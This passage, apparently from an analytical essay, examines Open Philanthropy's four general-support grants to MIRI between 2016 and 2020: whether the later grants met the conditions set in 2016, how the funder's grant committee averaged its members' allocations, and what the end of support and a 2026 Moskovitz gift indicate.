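The new strategy grew out of some unexpected successes. In a March 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on training large new AI systems, and for a week the article was the most visited page on the magazine's website. Later that year Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its sales show that their argument reached a large audience, but not that it persuaded readers or changed any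 government's policy.

It is hard to say how much of the wider change in opinion MIRI caused. MIRI gave much of the credit to the release of ChatGPT and to public warnings from two eminent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MIRI had been making that argument for about 20 years, and it probably influenced some of the people who later popularized it. But many of them might have reached the same view even without MIRI, once they saw what the new systems could do.

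Open Philanthropy had worried that MIRI was putting mainstream researchers off the subject. If it was, the effect didn't last long enough to stop many of them from signing the statement. It might still have delayed useful research by several years, but nobody has measured that.

A newer criticism is that people who worried about AI sped up its development. Ngo argued in a sequel, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the previous decade, and that the three leading companies pushed ahead in the name of safety. He mainly criticized researchers who worked on practical methods in or near those companies, and MIRI had stayed out of that work. But one commenter on his retrospective suggested that drawing attention to advanced AI will always lead some people to race towards it. By that argument, if MIRI deserves credit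 for spreading the warning, it also deserves some blame for the race.

Wei Dai criticised MIRI more directly in the discussion of Ngo's retrospective. He said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying a small team to try to build a self-improving AI. Ngo asked for a source showing that MIRI still planned this in 2016. Dai cited a plan from about 2013 and what a former employee had told him about MIRI's recruitment. As far as he could remember or find, MIRI hadn't clearly retracted the plan until much later. Ngo also thought the plan would have done little harm, because MIRI meant to solve agent foundations before building anything, and it never got past that step. This answer is reasonable and fits MIRI's published record. The institute spent the following years on theory and experimental software, and there is no sign that it came near to building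 a dangerous system.

### How much one outcome can show

Even if everyone agreed that MIRI's research had failed, this would be weak evidence that Open Philanthropy made a mistake, because good high-risk grants usually fail too. Suppose a good grant of this kind has a 10% chance of a great success, a bad one has a 1% chance, and an observer initially thinks the MIRI grant is equally likely to be either. Seeing no great success should lower the observer's confidence that the grant was good only from 50% to about 48%. A great success would raise it to about 91%, but only if the grant had caused it.

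The 2016 grant can't have caused much. MIRI already had logical induction before it received the money. By the time the work on inner alignment was nearly ready, in late 2018, MIRI had raised far more from other donors, and the book came out nine years after the grant. MIRI's lowest spending projection for 2016 was $1.8 million. Even if it had spent only that much each year through 2019, its total spending from 2016 through 2020 would have been about $14.6 million, so the $500,000 grant was at most 3.4% of the total. The grant's share of the credit or blame is probably smaller still, since MIRI would have done much of the same work without it.

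## Whether the later grants met the conditions set in 2016

Between October 2017 and February 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $14.1 million for general support, 28 times the original grant. In 2016 it had written down what it would need to see before it continued funding MIRI, so anyone can compare the later grants with those conditions.

### The tests and their dates

Open Philanthropy had set no condition for renewing in 2017. Its two tests applied from August 2018, when it expected to reassess MIRI in more depth. MIRI could meet the looser test with a better case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive machine learning results or other new benefits. The stricter test, for 2018 or 2019, required a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable. Open Philanthropy also said it would probably give more if there were a strong argument that the research was both relevant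 and technically impressive.

The conditions Open Philanthropy set in 2016 were forecasts of its own behaviour, and MIRI had not agreed to them as terms. Departing from them would therefore not have broken a promise to MIRI. But Open Philanthropy had published its reasoning largely for the benefit of other donors, who might reasonably have taken a later renewal as a sign that MIRI had met the conditions.

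### The 2017 grant

Without waiting for 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, 14 months after the first grant. The money was mostly for the salaries of researchers, engineers and support staff. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for increasing its support sooner than it had expected. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of the funder's close advisors rated them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fitted that description as well and was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

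The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants for work on AI risk, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI. Earlier that year it had given OpenAI eight times as much. This reason is unrelated to the quality of MIRI's work, but it supports the idea that Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant smaller because of what it might signal.

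The advisors were still unconvinced. Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of their opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. A funder can believe this while expecting the research to fail, and hits-based giving relies on claims of this kind.

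By Open Philanthropy's account, then, the case that MIRI's research was valuable had become stronger, which was the stricter test for 2018 and 2019. It is less clear that MIRI had met the condition for an increase. The new review was evidence of technical quality, but Open Philanthropy did not report what the reviewer thought about relevance, if anything. The case was also no easier for outsiders to evaluate. In 2016 they could read and dispute nine reviews, but the 2017 announcement gave only the overall verdict of one.

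The length of the grant mattered as much as its size. A three-year award made in October 2017 would last until October 2020, covering the whole period in which Open Philanthropy had planned to scrutinize MIRI more closely. Unless Open Philanthropy withdrew the award, MIRI would receive an average of $1.25 million a year whatever a reassessment found.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had decided against giving MIRI about $3 million over two years, chiefly because of its reservations about agent foundations. It now committed more than that in total, at a slightly lower yearly rate, with many of the same reservations. It could have made another one-year grant at the higher rate and reconsidered after a year. The best argument for the longer commitment is one it had made in 2016, that dependable support would help MIRI plan. Longer funding lets an employer promise researchers more than a year's pay,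 which makes them easier to hire.

### How much one favourable review should count

The dozen earlier reviewers were mostly unimpressed, but most of their reviews were about other papers. Only Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano had reviewed logical induction in 2016, when MIRI had not yet written it up. The one enthusiastic review of logical induction is therefore compatible with every criticism of *Asymptotic Convergence*.

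A funder looking for rare successes should also care more about a group's best result than its average. If MIRI could produce one excellent piece of theory, it would matter little that it wrote three forgettable papers first. An outstanding researcher admired one of the five results from 2016, which was a good reason to doubt the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student.

How a funder finds its reviewer affects how strong the review is as evidence. Suppose Open Philanthropy was initially 20% confident that MIRI's programme was promising. Suppose also that a leading researcher has a 60% chance of being enthusiastic about logical induction if the programme is promising, and a 15% chance if it isn't. If the funder picks one such researcher in advance and gets an enthusiastic review, its confidence should rise to 50%.

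But suppose six researchers read the paper and judge it independently, and the funder hears only that at least one of them loved it. This has a 62% chance of happening even if the programme is unpromising, so the funder's confidence should rise only to 29%. Open Philanthropy didn't say how it found the reviewer or how many comparable people had read the paper without getting excited. Its remark that it had previously found nobody like this suggests that it had been looking, or at least paying attention, for some time.

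An outstanding machine learning researcher like the reviewer is a good judge of whether a theorem is new and important. But whether the theorem will help make advanced AI safe depends on what kind of AI people build, and the reviewer had no obvious advantage in predicting that over Open Philanthropy's advisors, several of whom were machine learning researchers themselves. Even with the new review to consider, the advisors were still doubtful on balance. Dewey, who had seen the result presented in 2016, published an estimate in 2017 that this kind of research had about a 10% chance of being very helpful.

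Open Philanthropy seems to have understood these limits. It said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any laboratory because of such a review alone, and that the review mattered because of the original case for MIRI, including the institute's thoughtfulness, shared values and history in the field. But Open Philanthropy had already judged that this case, with its doubts included, justified $500,000 a year. The review and the reduced worry about endorsement therefore have to explain the other $750,000 a year. A larger grant was defensible, but a single review was a weak basis for an increase of that size over three years.

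### The committee that set the next two grants

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had changed how it decided what to give MIRI and some of its other large grantees in the effective altruism community. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) explains that Open Philanthropy formed a small committee of its own staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations, rather than relying on one program officer's recommendation. The document does not name the members, and Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in 2017, so outsiders could not tell which members had ties to MIRI.

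The committee worked in these steps:

1. The organisations submitted material about their work, and the members read it.
2. The members met to discuss the organisations, including how much more money each could use.
3. Each member divided a set budget among the organisations. Members could also save part of it for later.
4. Open Philanthropy averaged the members' figures to decide the size of each grant.

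Open Philanthropy chose averaging over a majority vote or a consensus to leave room for individual judgement. Suppose five committee members are dividing $20 million. Three would give MIRI nothing, one would give it $3 million and one $7 million. MIRI gets the average, $2 million, although most of the committee wouldn't have funded it.

This method suits a funder that wants to back unusual ideas, and Open Philanthropy said it hoped to preserve its "hits-based philosophy". But it fits badly with the 2016 tests, under which Open Philanthropy would have asked whether the case for MIRI had improved enough to justify another grant. Nobody had to answer that question under the new method. A few members with a high opinion of MIRI could secure a substantial renewal even if the others thought MIRI had failed every test.

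In 2016 Open Philanthropy compared its grant to MIRI with what it expected to give good academics working on AI safety. When the committee divided its budget, it compared MIRI with other organisations in the effective altruism community, some of which did no technical research. MIRI could do well in that comparison even if its research was no more convincing than before.

Open Philanthropy said it needed a committee because it found it hard to decide how much to give each of these grantees as they grew, and hard to understand their strengths and weaknesses well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their money it provided. It also thought individual donors sometimes believed it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. It hoped involving more people would make its decisions less idiosyncratic, though it described the members as "a small set of close-in people".

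### The 2019 and 2020 grants

The committee's first grant to MIRI came in February 2019, two and a half years after the original grant and midway through the period the tests covered. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the amount as $2,652,500 over two years, on top of what MIRI was still due from 2017. The planned activities included research, internships, a summer fellowship and workshops for computer scientists.

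That total includes money Open Philanthropy added in November 2019. MIRI later put the second half of the 2019 grant at about $1.06 million, which suggests that the original award was about $2.1 million and the addition about $500,000.

Open Philanthropy explained in one sentence that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and that the committee's combined judgements had determined the amount. It mentioned none of the three things it had said it would probably need.

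The public evidence at the time doesn't show whether the later grants met the conditions. MIRI had few results to show from its machine learning agenda, and three months earlier it had announced that it would keep its newest research private by default, which made its work harder to evaluate. It had done some useful work on inner alignment, but the paper on it was unfinished. Open Philanthropy could have counted MIRI's workshops and fellowships as new benefits of another kind, but it didn't say whether it had.

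On the most charitable reading, MIRI had already met the stricter test in 2017, when Open Philanthropy said that the case for MIRI's research was much more robust. If nothing had changed since, MIRI still met the test, which would justify continuing at the 2017 rate. It wouldn't explain why Open Philanthropy roughly doubled the rate, assuming both grants were spread evenly over their terms.

In February 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750, and gave almost exactly the same reason as in 2019. It used the same wording when it announced $7.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement and does no comparable technical research. Open Philanthropy evidently used standard language for the committee's grants, so the wording is very little evidence of what the members thought of MIRI.

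MIRI (2020) announced the two-year award in April as the largest it had received. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, the award would provide $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. That spring, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had predicted, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000.

Some of the 2020 money came from outside Open Philanthropy's usual source, Good Ventures. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records Good Ventures' share as $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later abandoned the partnership, but MIRI still received the full amount and reported only that other funders had replaced Delo's share.

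| Award | Amount | Length | Average per year | How the funder decided | Main reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | Staff judgement after an extensive review | Uncertainty about its assessment, MIRI's earlier work, a more varied field |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | Staff investigation | One very positive review, less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
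| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Average of the committee's votes | Advantages and disadvantages much as before |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Average of the committee's votes | Advantages and disadvantages much as before |

The four grants total $14,606,250. Because their terms overlapped, the yearly averages understate how much MIRI had available at some points.

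Most of the growth in Open Philanthropy's grants after 2017 may have followed MIRI's own growth. A grant of $1.25 million a year, meant to cover about half the budget, implies a budget of about $2.5 million. By 2020 MIRI's expected budget had nearly tripled to about $7.3 million a year, while Open Philanthropy's share had risen only from about half to 60%. The committee may not have aimed for a fixed share, but a funder that does will pay more each time its grantee expands, even if it hasn't decided that the grantee has improved.

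### The reassessment that did not appear

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the deeper reassessment it had planned for 2018. Its announcements of the 2019 and 2020 grants referred readers to what it had already written. In 2016 it also said it would add the details of its judgement of agent foundations to its explanation of the first grant. A copy of that explanation from April 2024 still contains the promise but not the details. Dewey's 2017 essay covered much of the same material, but he wrote it as his personal view.

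Committee members read MIRI's submissions and discussed them, so they may have reassessed it privately. But Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it wasn't vetting these grantees as thoroughly as it would have liked. Before giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it had commissioned reviews from eight academics and spent 100 hours of Dewey's time, but it published one sentence of reasoning for a later grant 15 times as large.

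A funder has good reasons to write less about a grantee it already knows. Open Philanthropy cut back its public explanations of most grants after 2016, so MIRI was not a special case. A second full review might also have taken a lot of MIRI's time and reached the same uncertain conclusion. Still, other donors had no new assessment to rely on during the years when MIRI spent the most. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one commenter was still asking for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the previous several years. The commenter understood that MIRI had deliberately withheld most of its work, and thought this made it hard to justify asking the public for large sums.

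### After 2020

The 2020 grant seems to have been the last general support Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. A 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2019 grant lists the 2017 and 2020 grants as related, along with $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work. It lists no later general support. In November 2020, another $50,000 went through MIRI to AI Impacts, which studied strategic questions about advanced AI. According to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)*, that money was for AI Impacts' own work.

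MIRI (2024) explained that it hadn't needed to raise money because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research while it reconsidered its strategy. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years, partly because its investments had done well.

This suggests that MIRI may not have asked Open Philanthropy for another grant when the last one ran out in early 2022. The committee disbanded in February 2022, two years after the award, and two of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking teams took over its role. MIRI therefore lost the arrangement that had produced its last two grants at about the time a renewal would have been due, though the timing may be a coincidence.

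By the end of 2024 MIRI was looking for funding again, mainly for its new work on policy and public communication. It didn't know how many of the funders who had paid for its research in 2019 would pay for this work. It was still unsure a year later, when it launched its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI 2025). MIRI clearly wasn't counting on Open Philanthropy, but it didn't report that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund it.

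Eliezer Yudkowsky has given the closest thing to an account of a refusal. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person which views would determine MIRI's chances of funding. They pointed to work by two Open Philanthropy researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Cotra's 2020 forecast put the median date for human-level AI about 30 years away, and Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky thought both were badly wrong. He understood the staff to mean that MIRI should argue from these premises if it wanted funding.

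Yudkowsky presented this as a memory he wanted others to check, and described himself as an outsider who hadn't engaged much with what he considered a lost cause. Some of the replies disputed his broader claim about what effective altruists believed. One commenter had run an exercise with eight Future of Humanity Institute staff in 2017, and their middle estimate for human-level AI was 2034. Another remembered that many people at the time, including close advisors to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected it within 10 to 20 years. These replies don't settle what the staff told Yudkowsky about MIRI.

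Even if he remembered correctly, believing that advanced AI was 30 years away is a strange reason to stop funding agent foundations. In 2016 the advisors thought this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. A longer wait would have made MIRI's theory a better investment by giving it more time to mature. Believing the danger was low is a more straightforward reason, because it reduces the value of any attempt to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI's later campaign to halt AI development is also much harder to justify if the danger is small and distant.

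Open Philanthropy has not publicly explained why its support for MIRI ended. Some people in the AI safety community came to believe that MIRI could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy, but neither organisation seems to have confirmed this.

In 2026 MIRI received its largest gift from anyone connected with the funder. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, more than two-thirds of the four earlier grants combined. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and the fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million. If MIRI started the year with the $10 million it had expected, these gifts brought its funds to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its planned rate of spending.

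MIRI credited Moskovitz by name and didn't mention Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. A gift from Moskovitz could be separate from Coefficient Giving's grants, although he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of its money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains. But Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated late in 2025 that Moskovitz had a personal fortune of about $11 billion outside the foundation. He could afford to give MIRI $10 million on his own, and MIRI's announcement doesn't show whether a grantmaker recommended the gift.

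The gift is therefore not evidence that Coefficient Giving had changed its mind. It also provides almost no evidence about agent foundations, because by the time Moskovitz gave the money, MIRI supported only a small amount of technical AI safety research and spent most of its effort on persuading the public and governments.

### What each view would have predicted

If Open Philanthropy was making a high-risk bet and learning as it went, its support should have risen after good news and fallen after bad. The 2017 grant fits this pattern well, because Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it wanted to see logical induction written up, and it gave more money after MIRI wrote it up and an expert admired it. The end of support also fits, if Open Philanthropy decided against another grant after MIRI reported in late 2020 that its private research programme had largely failed. The 2019 and 2020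 grants fit poorly, because they tripled the yearly rate of the 2017 grant and Open Philanthropy cited no new evidence about the research.

Loyalty to insiders would explain those two grants better. A critic could note that a committee of unnamed people close to the funder approved larger and larger sums for a familiar organisation and stopped mentioning the tests it had been due to face. But Open Philanthropy set up the committee partly because it thought these grantees needed more oversight, which someone protecting friends would be unlikely to do. It also applied the method to several organisations and publicly admitted the method's limits.

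Events after 2020 are harder to reconcile with loyalty to MIRI. A loyal funder would presumably have offered it more money, or at least left it confident of a good reception if it asked for help. Instead, MIRI was unsure of its old funders' support, and one of its founders described himself as an outsider. The people who had been close to MIRI may have left or lost influence by then, so this is better evidence against lasting loyalty than against favouritism in 2016 or 2019.

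If the 2016 reviews measured the wrong thing, better-qualified readers should gradually have recognised the value of MIRI's work, and the 2017 reviewer is the best example of one who did. But one would also expect the advisors to have become more favourable, since they had years to think about logical induction and some knew MIRI's researchers. Open Philanthropy still described itself as sceptical in 2017, and in 2019 and 2020 it reported no change in the basic case. It gave MIRI much more money but never announced that it had come to believe in the research.

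A more ordinary explanation accounts for the 2019 and 2020 grants at least as well as any of these. Open Philanthropy had a lot of money and few established organisations to give it to, MIRI was growing, and a committee found it easier to adjust the size of a grant than to ask whether the original doubts still justified stopping. The 2016 conditions could have lapsed because nobody had the job of applying them, without anyone favouring a friend or discovering that the research was good.

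The end of general support would be more informative if either side disclosed whether MIRI had applied for more. A refusal in 2022 would suggest that Open Philanthropy had finally acted on its doubts, or on its disagreement with MIRI about how dangerous AI was. If MIRI never applied, the end of the grants shows only that MIRI had enough money.
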